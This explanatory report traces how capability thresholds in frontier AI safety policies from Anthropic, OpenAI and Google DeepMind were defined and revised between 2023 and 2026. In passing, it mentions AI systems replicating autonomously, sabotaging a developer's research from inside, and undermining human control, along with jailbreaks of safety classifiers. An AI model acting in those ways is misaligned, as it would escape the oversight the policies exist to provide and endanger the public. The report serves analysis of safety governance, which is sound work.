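# How long capability thresholds in frontier AI safety policies last

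## What is a capability threshold, and what should happen when a model reaches it?

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability in an AI model at which the model's developer has promised to apply stronger safeguards. For example, a model reaches one common threshold when it can give people with little training serious help in making a biological weapon. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set these thresholds in frontier safety policies, which are their published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Other developers followed, and several governments have since made these policies a legal requirement.

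A threshold comes with an if-then commitment. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer will have certain safeguards in place. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer will hold the model back, or stop building more capable ones, until they are. This form suits dangers that do not exist yet. In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) judged that Claude 2, its best model at the time, did not pose a significant risk of catastrophe, but that the next generation might.

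### One example, from threat to halt

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, worked through a full example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). It starts from the threat that a person with the right expertise could make certain chemical or biological weapons on a fairly modest budget. Few people have that expertise, and very few of them want to use it this way. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would make that expertise available to anyone with access to the model.

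The capability is what a model would need to be able to do to make that threat real. In Karnofsky's version, the model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The essay's notes give rough figures for this: the person has a college education but no deep relevant experience, has perhaps $50,000 and six months, and would have a chance of success above 10%.

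Testing for this capability is hard. The ideal experiment would give one group of determined novices the model and a second group only textbooks and search engines, then count how many in each group built the weapon. The difference between the groups is the model's uplift, or how much more people can do with the model than without it. Nobody can run that experiment, since it would mean making and releasing weapons. Researchers can approximate it with laboratory tasks on a harmless organism, but this is slow and expensive. Most tests in 2024 were much simpler, such as sets of biology questions. Such a question set is a rule-out test. A model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to replace an expert, so failure shows that it is safely below the threshold. Passing does not show that a model has reached the threshold, because a model that answers every question may still be useless to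 a novice in a laboratory.

The reliability of a rule-out test depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance. A model may fail because testers prompted it badly, gave it no tools, or left in place the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. In 2023, Anthropic therefore counted a model as dangerous if it could reach the capability after extra training and tooling that cost less than 1% of the original training. Anthropic reasoned that someone who stole the model could remove the refusals for about that price.

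Developers also need time to react, so many set an early-warning level below the real threshold. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing power that training would have needed without any improvement in methods). It aimed to have the tests trigger while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the real danger. A model that just missed the early-warning level at one test would grow at most fourfold before the next, and the remaining margin would let training continue during testing. The scheme depends on knowing how far below the danger a given test score lies, and Anthropic acknowledged that the science of such evaluations was young.

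When a model reaches a capability threshold, safeguards should apply, and the Carnegie Endowment essay calls for two kinds. Deployment safeguards, such as refusals, monitoring and filters, keep users from getting dangerous help. Security keeps outsiders from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Anthropic named its set of safeguards AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), after the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. ASL-3 included security that would make terrorists or criminal hackers unlikely to steal the weights, and many dozens of hours of testing in which leading experts tried to break the protections. To show that safeguards are sufficient, a developer needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low in a given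 setting. In 2023 Anthropic thought that developers generally could not produce affirmative evidence that a model was safe.

The last part is to halt if the safeguards are not in place. In Karnofsky's example, the developer should then neither deploy nor even store such a model. Under Anthropic's first policy, which was more detailed, the company would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it would write new tests, update the policy and resume training. If the model really was close to the threshold, training would resume only once the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

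METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, also suggested in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that a developer might continue past its limits if rivals' models posed unacceptable risks and every other remedy had failed. The developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. This is an early form of the competitor clause, a provision that makes a developer's safeguards depend on what rival developers do.

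### Where the idea came from and how far it spread

Paul Christiano and METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea in 2023. Anthropic credited them in its policy, which took effect on September 19, a week before METR published its own description. METR did not expect voluntary promises to be enough and presented them as a first step that cautious companies could take before regulation.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind came next, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) still had only these three policies to compare in August 2024. By then, more companies had promised to write one. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) reports that 16 developers signed up at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and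 in extreme cases not to develop or deploy a model at all. The text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), adds a condition that has proved difficult to meet: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul* (2024), 27 countries also agreed to work on shared thresholds of their own.

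METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published a policy by December 2025. Not all of these policies contain a full if-then commitment. METR found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists several Seoul signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, as having published no policy. Five large developers issued new or fuller versions of their policies as legal deadlines approached in 2026, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and truly independent audits.

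### Three vocabularies

The three companies with the longest-standing policies use different words for similar things. The table gives their main terms, with each company's lower biological threshold as an example. Anthropic's wording comes from the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The other two companies' wording is as METR quoted it in December 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
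|---|---|---|---|
| Main terms | Capability thresholds; AI Safety Levels (ASLs) for sets of safeguards | High and Critical | Critical Capability Levels (CCLs); since April 2026 also Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) in some domains |
| Biological threshold | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds in obtaining and using potentially catastrophic weapons | Meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables novices to create known threats | Uplift for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
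| What follows | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which Anthropic activated in May 2025 | At High, safeguards before deployment; at Critical, safeguards during development as well | Mitigations, without which the model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm |

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* distinguishes two capability levels. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could open routes that never existed before. OpenAI does not wait for proof before it acts on either. In August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* only that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a coming model.

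All three companies measure uplift against a fixed point in the past. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. Anthropic's first policy used the search engines and textbooks of 2023. If companies instead compared each new model with those already on sale, the industry could pass the threshold through many small increases in danger without any one model reaching it. Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from its baseline for a related reason, to avoid a "race to the bottom".

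### Why developers fixed thresholds in advance

METR hoped that thresholds would let people who disagreed about AI risk agree on a policy. Those who expected dangerous models soon would get safeguards soon, while those who thought the fear exaggerated would give up little beyond the cost of testing. This works only if the tests are accurate, and METR warned that they might miss real dangers or raise constant false alarms. Setting thresholds in advance also helped a company see which protections to build first, and served as a trial run for regulation.

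When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it listed four hopes it had had for the policy and judged whether each had been met (Anthropic 2026). One was that the policy would act as an internal forcing function: if a model could not launch without certain safeguards, staff would build them. Anthropic thinks this worked. To meet ASL-3, it developed classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, and it put the full set of safeguards into effect in May 2025 at reasonable cost. But Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company justified the rewrite partly by arguing that very costly requirements had given it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed.

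The company also hoped for a race to the top, in which rivals would adopt similar policies that would become industry standards or law. Much of this happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted comparable policies, and California, New York and the European Union began to require published frameworks. But the spread of these documents doesn't show whether the promises in them became stronger.

The other two hopes largely failed, by Anthropic's own account. One hope was that thresholds would create consensus about risk. When a model crossed one, Anthropic would take its evidence to other companies and to governments and press them to act as well. In practice, the company often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case to others. The other hope was that governments would act at the higher thresholds, where one company could not provide the necessary safeguards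 alone, such as protection against misuse by states. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that governments had moved slowly and that safety had gained little traction at the federal level in the United States.

### Four ways a threshold can expire

Companies expected their early policies to change. Anthropic left the levels above ASL-3 undefined in 2023 because a full set would "almost certainly not stand the test of time", and the Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons. But a threshold can stop working in several ways, and a policy's new version number does not show which one has occurred.

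The test for a threshold can saturate, meaning that models score so high that it no longer distinguishes stronger models from weaker ones. The developer then has no means of showing that a model is below the threshold, even though no one has changed the threshold's wording or made any decision about it. The clearest case is biology, where Anthropic reported in 2026 that its models passed most of the quick tests. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that stronger models were released before the results came in. A developer in this position can look for a harder test, or apply the safeguards without waiting for an answer, as Anthropic did.

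A developer can also change a threshold's definition, which can move a model from above the threshold to below it, or the reverse, even though the model hasn't changed. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped a threshold for models able to do the work of an entry-level researcher. Williams and Freund describe the remaining threshold as one for models able to compress two years of AI progress into one. A model could meet the old description and still fall well short of the new one. Some redefinitions are honest corrections of a poorly defined threshold, so each needs a comparison of the old and new wording.

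Changes to the required response are easier to miss because the threshold can stay the same. The same revision removed Anthropic's promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. It also moved a demanding security standard, meant to stop states from stealing model weights, from the company's own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Existing safeguards stayed in force, but the revision changed what Anthropic committed to do at higher levels of capability.

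Finally, the threat behind a threshold may no longer be the one that matters. The Carnegie Endowment essay warned in 2024 that the dangers then getting attention might prove the wrong ones. Better defenses could also make a threshold obsolete. For example, strict controls on the sale of synthetic DNA might leave even a novice with good advice unable to build a weapon. Attention to a threat can also fade. Autonomous replication is the ability of a model to copy itself and survive without human help. It was one of METR's two leading examples in 2023 and one of the two capabilities that defined Anthropic's ASL-3, but by December 2025 METR listed it among the capabilities that only some policies cover. This shift is only weak evidence that the danger has receded, because attention may simply have moved elsewhere.

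One kind of expiry can lead to another. Anthropic said three things together led it to change its required responses in 2026: a political climate hostile to regulation, higher safeguards that no company could achieve alone, and tests that no longer produced clear results.

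## How has Anthropic rewritten its thresholds since 2023?

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. The revisions of October 2024 and February 2026 changed how the whole policy works. The other six changed particular thresholds, safeguards or procedures.

The first version fixed many details in advance. It listed tasks to test for autonomous replication, and a model with an overall success rate of 50% on them needed ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic also listed those safeguards, including a maximum time for responding to jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's protections). The company had not yet defined the next level, ASL-4, but promised to write the tests for it before training any model that needed ASL-3.

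### Version 2.0: fewer fixed rules

In October 2024, Anthropic changed how it would decide whether a model was capable of catastrophic harm. It left in place its central promise not to train or deploy such models without safeguards that made the risk acceptable.

Autonomous replication no longer triggered ASL-3. Instead, a model with strong autonomous abilities would reach a "checkpoint", where Anthropic would test it more closely and speed up its work on better safeguards. Anthropic explained in its changelog that the original trigger had been a stopgap while it worked out what the threats were, and that it no longer thought these abilities called for ASL-3. The same revision added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. Progress might then become too fast for the company to evaluate new risks in time.

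Anthropic also stopped specifying the tests in advance, as it had under version 1.0, and version 2.0 instead required staff to make an affirmative case, using the best evidence they had, that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic argued that a fixed test could miss a new danger or set off safeguards long before they were needed. Its most accurate tests also changed so often that asking the board to approve each one had become impractical.

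In one respect this is stricter than a pass mark, because the company has to show that a model is safe rather than wait for a test to show that it is dangerous. But it is harder for outsiders to check. Anyone who sees a test score can tell whether it is above 50%, whereas Anthropic's own staff judge what counts as "sufficiently far".

Version 2.0 dropped two other numbers, the sixfold buffer below the real danger and the 1% figure for elicitation. It asked testers instead to match the effort they would expect from real adversaries, and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results. Anthropic said that specific methods quickly became outdated and that the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise buffer. It kept the rule that a fourfold increase in effective compute called for new tests, but doubled the other limit from three months of improvements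 made after training to six. Anthropic said the shorter interval had led teams to test often when they should have been improving the tests.

Anthropic also replaced much of its list of ASL-3 safeguards with a description of what they had to achieve, and moved the details into a separate plan that it called non-binding. The plan described four layers of protection against misuse: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring, and rapid repair when someone finds a jailbreak. It also listed many security measures, such as requiring more than one person to authorize access to model weights. The plan showed what Anthropic intended to build without committing the company to build exactly that, an approach Anthropic extended to a much larger part of its policy in 2026.

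Anthropic narrowed some requirements. Access controls and monitoring could now replace intensive expert testing for internal use and for sufficiently trusted users, though general release still required the testing. Anthropic also stopped requiring ASL-2 safeguards, the level below ASL-3, to protect against distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's outputs. It judged that models at that level were not yet dangerous enough for distillation to matter.

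The revision also required staff to write a Capability Report on what a model could do and a Safeguards Report on how well the protections worked. Other staff would criticize these assessments, outside experts would contribute to them, and Anthropic would publish overviews.

### The lapses under version 1.0

Along with version 2.0, Anthropic published a review of how well it had followed version 1.0. It reported four lapses:

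- It finished its most recent round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It said the extra time had gone into better elicitation.
- It replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with others that it considered better, without updating the policy. The wording was ambiguous about whether it had to.
- Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts.
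- In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The delay and the change of tasks do look harmless. The weak elicitation matters more, because it could have hidden a dangerous ability. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models' abilities, and it began to track such gaps systematically.

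Anthropic handled the other three lapses at least partly by changing the rules. It lengthened the testing interval, clarified the ambiguous wording and dropped the precise buffer. It concluded that it needed more flexible policies and a better way to track compliance. The changes had good technical reasons, particularly for the buffer, which no one knew how to measure. But the numbers in version 1.0 had also made the lapses visible. Tests supported only by rough predictions of future capabilities would probably have complied with version 2.0.

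### Two changes just before ASL-3 took effect

In version 2.1, of March 31, 2025, Anthropic withdrew its promise to write the next level's tests in advance. It promised only to reconsider its whole list of capability thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards. It reasoned that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups, so tying each group to a numbered level added complexity for no benefit. That may be true, but the old promise set a deadline by which tests had to exist, while the new review can end without any new tests.

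Anthropic defined more of the dangers beyond ASL-3 in this version. It added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state program develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split the AI research threshold into a lower level, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and a higher one, the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically.

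Version 2.2 followed on May 14, 2025, and changed a single footnote about which attackers the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. Previously, the only insiders out of scope were highly sophisticated employees working under a state's control. The new version put all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state out of scope.

Anthropic argued that neither of the threats behind ASL-3 required protection against insiders who could steal a model's weights. For weapons, it worried about large numbers of users gaining access to a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on almost any question, than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. For automated AI research, the main threat was that an AI system would sabotage the company's work from inside, which does not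 depend on theft. An insider who published the weights would also give everyone a model without safeguards, so the argument about weapons depends on Anthropic's estimate that theft is less likely than a jailbreak.

Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect that same month. The timing suggests that it may have adjusted the standard to what it could meet, although its stated reasons were only about the threats.

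### Version 3.0: separating plans from recommendations

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower AI research threshold, but said that such conclusions were becoming more difficult and more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model without waiting for a clear result. Anthropic replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

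Under the old policy, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did, though a footnote allowed for an exception. Version 3.0 separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem, since the total risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

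Anthropic wrote that it had also considered keeping the old structure and defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet. It rejected this option because doing so would have undermined the policy's purpose.

The core of version 3 lists the company's plans beside its industry-wide recommendations for four thresholds. The July 2026 wording is roughly as follows.

| Threshold | Anthropic's plan, whatever rivals do | Recommendation for the whole industry |
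|---|---|---|
| Help with known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help with new types of chemical or biological weapons | Extend such protections to more uses of the model; propose ways to detect and respond to the threats | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security that can stop state-level theft |
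| Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings | Describe the systems, the monitoring and the risk in Risk Reports | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research in key fields, starting with AI itself | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, better internal attacks on its own safeguards, and externally reviewed Risk Reports | A strong argument covering state-backed users, thieves, insiders with full access and the AI systems themselves |

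Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation for known types of weapons and for misaligned systems, though it doesn't guarantee that it will. The gap between the two columns is much wider for automated research, where the recommendation includes controls that could restrain even the company's chief executive, while the plan consists mainly of research, monitoring and reporting.

The recommendations also continue a change that began in 2024. Version 1.0 listed safeguards, version 2.0 described outcomes, and version 3.0 asks for a strong argument that the outcome has been achieved. Anthropic had come to see fixed lists for future models as "overly rigid". It still uses the ASL names, but only for protections already in place. It acknowledges that one developer may accept an argument that another would find weak, and thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are good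 enough. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision about its models.

Williams and Freund point out that the new policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons or mentions cyber operations, which the old one had listed only as a capability under active assessment. Anthropic didn't explain either omission, but they suggest it may now think these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The company also dropped its promise that, once a model crossed the lower AI research threshold, it would make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks of misalignment. It now includes a similar argument in its recommendations for the industry.

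### What is still a commitment, and what is now a goal

Version 3 contains fewer promises about safeguards than earlier versions and more promises about disclosure. The clearest safeguard promise is to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Some further promises depend on what Anthropic's competitors do. According to Williams and Freund, it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even its unconditional promises.

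Anthropic's main promise about disclosure is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The older Capability Reports covered what a model could do. In a Risk Report, Anthropic must also estimate how much risk remains after its safeguards, state whether it believes it has crossed any thresholds, and explain why the benefits justify going ahead. It must acknowledge a significant risk even if rival models make its own contribution to it small. If that comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the report also needs approval from the company's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board.

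Risk Reports cover publicly available models, as well as internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It must do the same within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research.

Anthropic staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and an expanded reporting policy published in March 2026 lets them ask informally whether something might be a violation. The company is not allowed to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. About once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

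Anthropic put its plans for future safeguards in a new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. The roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments. The company grades its own progress and may change the goals, but it says it will try not to make one easier merely because it cannot meet it.

Anthropic has already declared one of its goals complete. In February 2026, it set out to find jailbreaks of its biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding them. The deadline was January 1, 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system, compared it with the bounties it ran between April and September, and declared the goal complete on October 6. The goal had a deadline and a method of measurement, which made it more precise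 than anything the old policy had for ASL-4. But Anthropic chose the target, made the comparison and judged the result. If it had failed, the policy would have required only an explanation.

### Four revisions in four months

Anthropic revised version 3 four times between April and July 2026. Version 3.1, of April 2, clarified the AI research threshold and stated that the company remained free to pause development even when the policy did not require it. Anthropic said on its website that neither update significantly changed the policy's substance. In the policy's changelog, it also called the revision mostly a clarification, but acknowledged some substantive changes to the threshold.

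Version 3.2, of April 29, added outside scrutiny. Until then, the policy guaranteed external review of a Risk Report only if Anthropic both concluded that a model had crossed the AI research threshold and left so much out of the public version that readers could not judge its conclusions. Williams and Freund had criticized these conditions as narrow, and people inside the company decided whether each one was met. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request a review at any time. It also required that the trust approve the choice of reviewers and that its trustees receive regular briefings.

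The rules give those reviewers some independence. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the work cannot have close personal relationships there. They see a nearly unredacted version of the report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They must keep confidential information secret, but they can otherwise criticize the report, the redactions and the company's conduct during the review.

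Version 3.3, of May 26, reworded the threshold for new types of biological and chemical weapons and refined the rules for analyses between Risk Reports. Version 3.4, of July 8, reworded the AI research threshold again. Anthropic had promised to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promised to share them with at least 200 employees and to give the rest a version with few redactions, saying that the company's growth called for tighter control of sensitive information. Version 3.4 also required Anthropic to disclose every redaction in the public version. It allowed a report to describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so that staff would not have to rework it for last-minute developments.

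### Since July 2026

Version 3.4 was still the current policy on November 12, when Zinner (2026) linked to it in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* and found that the latest dated entry on Anthropic's policy page was the August Risk Report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on how the policy had changed since the previous report, so readers can follow the revisions without comparing the texts line by line.

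External review has also begun to produce public disagreement. METR read the unredacted section on AI research in the August report and, Zinner reports, thought that the public version understated how much progress had sped up. METR could not publish all of its evidence because Anthropic had redacted some of it, including forecasts for future models. On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met its AI research threshold, the point at which its plan calls for external review of Risk Reports.

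Anthropic has made other changes in practice that it has so far not written into the policy. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the Roadmap of October 19 includes a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for them. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei was prepared to extend the delay if safety and security had not improved enough by January.

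In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described Anthropic's recent steps as voluntary and hoped to formalize them over time. Nine months after removing its promise to pause, Anthropic was therefore holding models back based on its own judgment of what its safeguards had to achieve.

### The versions at a glance

| Version | Date | Removed or relaxed | Added or reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
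| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | (first version) | ASL-2 and ASL-3; promise to pause if safeguards are not ready |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Autonomous replication as a trigger; tests fixed in advance; sixfold buffer; three-month testing interval | Affirmative case; AI research threshold; Capability and Safeguards Reports |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Threshold for help to state weapons programs; AI research threshold split in two |
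| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | ASL-3 security against more kinds of insiders | Nothing |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Promise to pause; higher safeguards as company commitments; lower AI research threshold | Industry-wide recommendations; Roadmap; Risk Reports; external review in some cases |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Nothing | AI research threshold clarified; freedom to pause stated |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Nothing | Trust can request external review and must approve reviewers |
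| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Nothing clearly | Threshold for new biological and chemical weapons reworded |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Unredacted reports for all regular-clearance staff | AI research threshold reworded; redactions disclosed |

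## How have OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers changed theirs?

OpenAI has replaced its framework once since 2023 and announced in August 2026 that it was writing a new one. Google DeepMind is on its fourth version. Like Anthropic, both companies have removed fixed procedures and numbers, and now rely more on overall judgments of risk. But they have often disagreed about which dangers need a threshold.

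### OpenAI goes from four levels to two

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four kinds of risk: cyberattack, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI would run the same tests on each model without and with safeguards, and each time rate it as low, medium, high or critical in every category. It would release a model only if all its ratings with safeguards were medium or below, and would develop it further only if they were all high or below.

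OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced the earlier version that April, has only two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI removed the lower two, Low and Medium, because it had not used them in its day-to-day decisions. One critic, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, acknowledged that any decent new model would reach Medium, but argued that the lower levels had helped people compare models on a single scale of danger.

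OpenAI also changed its condition for release, and can now release a model that reaches High once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its Safety Advisory Group, a body of senior staff, judges this from a written Safeguards Report, and the company's leaders make the final decision. A model with safeguards no longer has to score lower on the original tests. There is a technical case for this, because capability tests cannot measure protections such as account monitoring or access restrictions. But release now depends on whether staff find an argument convincing, rather than on whether a rating falls within a fixed limit.

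### Risks that lost their thresholds

Since April 2025, OpenAI has tracked a capability only if the risk it poses meets five criteria. The risk must be plausible, measurable and severe, with "severe" meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be "net new", meaning that people could not already cause the same harm with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. And the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

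Persuasion did not meet these criteria. In 2023, the threshold for High was the ability to write material as persuasive as the work of a "country-wide change agent". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) leaves persuasion to the company's rules for model behavior, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. None of these sets a level of ability at which stronger safeguards apply.

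OpenAI moved other risks into new "Research Categories". It put nuclear and radiological weapons there because, in its view, nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and anyone trying to build one also faces physical barriers such as access to fissile material. OpenAI also split the old autonomy category into three. The ability to speed up AI research became a tracked category, while long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became Research Categories.

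In 2023, OpenAI rated a model as critical if it could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction. Replication is now a research category with no threshold, and the response listed for it is to make it a tracked category. Research categories can still add requirements. For instance, if a model has reached High in a tracked category and can act alone over long periods, staff must also report on safeguards against misalignment.

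Requiring a risk to be measurable rules out thresholds that no one can test, which the Seoul commitments also tried to avoid. But it also allows a developer to drop a threshold because the danger is hard to measure, even if the danger is no less serious.

### New wording for the thresholds that stayed

OpenAI also reworded the High and Critical levels for weapons and cyberattack. The zero-day exploits in the table are attacks on software through flaws that its makers do not yet know about.

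| Threshold | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons, High | Enables people with basic training to create a threat, or an expert to develop a new one | Enables people with a basic technical background to create a known threat |
| Weapons, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, enables anyone to create a known one, or completes the whole process with laboratory equipment | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process with laboratory equipment |
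| Cyber, High | Develops high-value exploits against hardened targets without human help, or carries out such operations from a detailed plan | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" |
| Cyber, Critical | Develops zero-day exploits "across all software projects", or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a goal alone | Develops zero-day exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems", or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a goal alone |

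The weapons thresholds became harder to reach. A model that let people with no training make a known weapon would have been rated Critical in 2023 but would be rated only High now. A model that helped an expert develop a new but only moderately dangerous agent would have been rated High in 2023 but would not clearly reach either level now.

OpenAI made its Critical cyber threshold easier to reach by replacing "all" software in the 2023 wording with "many" systems. In September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach Critical. It had found that Astra could discover and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That finding alone would not have met the 2023 threshold, so the revision made a commitment apply sooner.

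### An unfinished response to Critical

OpenAI never specified the safeguards it would require at the Critical threshold. For all three tracked categories, it promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out this gap soon after the framework was published. Read literally, the halt ends once OpenAI has written the standard, although another part of the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development. OpenAI could write both the requirement and the test for meeting it after a dangerous model already existed.

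OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but did not do so in time. On August 18, 2026, with preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold, it announced that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI still used the April 2025 version to classify Astra. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's protections from research to public release, but OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework yet.

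Some of the risks that OpenAI removed now appear in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has risk tiers for cyber offense, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Readers therefore need both policies to see how OpenAI treats manipulation or nuclear weapons.

### Google DeepMind's four versions

Google DeepMind published the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024 with seven Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). The table shows how the CCLs changed.

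| Domain | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acquires resources and runs copies of itself | Dropped | None | None |
| Biological or CBRN weapons | Two CCLs: non-experts with known threats; experts with new ones | One CCL: low-resourced actors and mass casualty events | One CCL: low- to medium-resourced actors and severe harm | Same CCL, plus a Tracked Capability Level (TCL) |
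| Cyberattack | Two CCLs: automated attacks on weakly defended targets; severe attacks by amateurs | Two CCLs: much cheaper attacks on weakly defended targets; tenfold savings on high-impact attacks | One CCL: high-impact attacks that add severe harm | Same |
| Manipulation | None | None | One exploratory CCL | Same |
| AI research | Two CCLs: acceleration; full automation | Two CCLs, reworded | Two CCLs, reworded | Same |
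| Undermining human control | None | Two CCLs | Two CCLs, for illustration only | One TCL |

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) merged its two biological CCLs and extended the domain to chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. But it also dropped its explicit mention of experts developing new weapons, a danger for which OpenAI and Anthropic both keep a separate threshold.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) dropped the CCL for automated attacks on poorly defended organizations. It also changed what the other misuse thresholds measure. In version 2.0, the main cyber CCL required a model to cut the cost of high-impact attacks by "an order of magnitude or more". Since version 3.0, the model must give enough help to add "expected harm at severe scale". The new threshold is closer to what people worry about but harder to test, because expected harm depends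 on how many people would try an attack and how well defenders would respond, as well as on the model's abilities.

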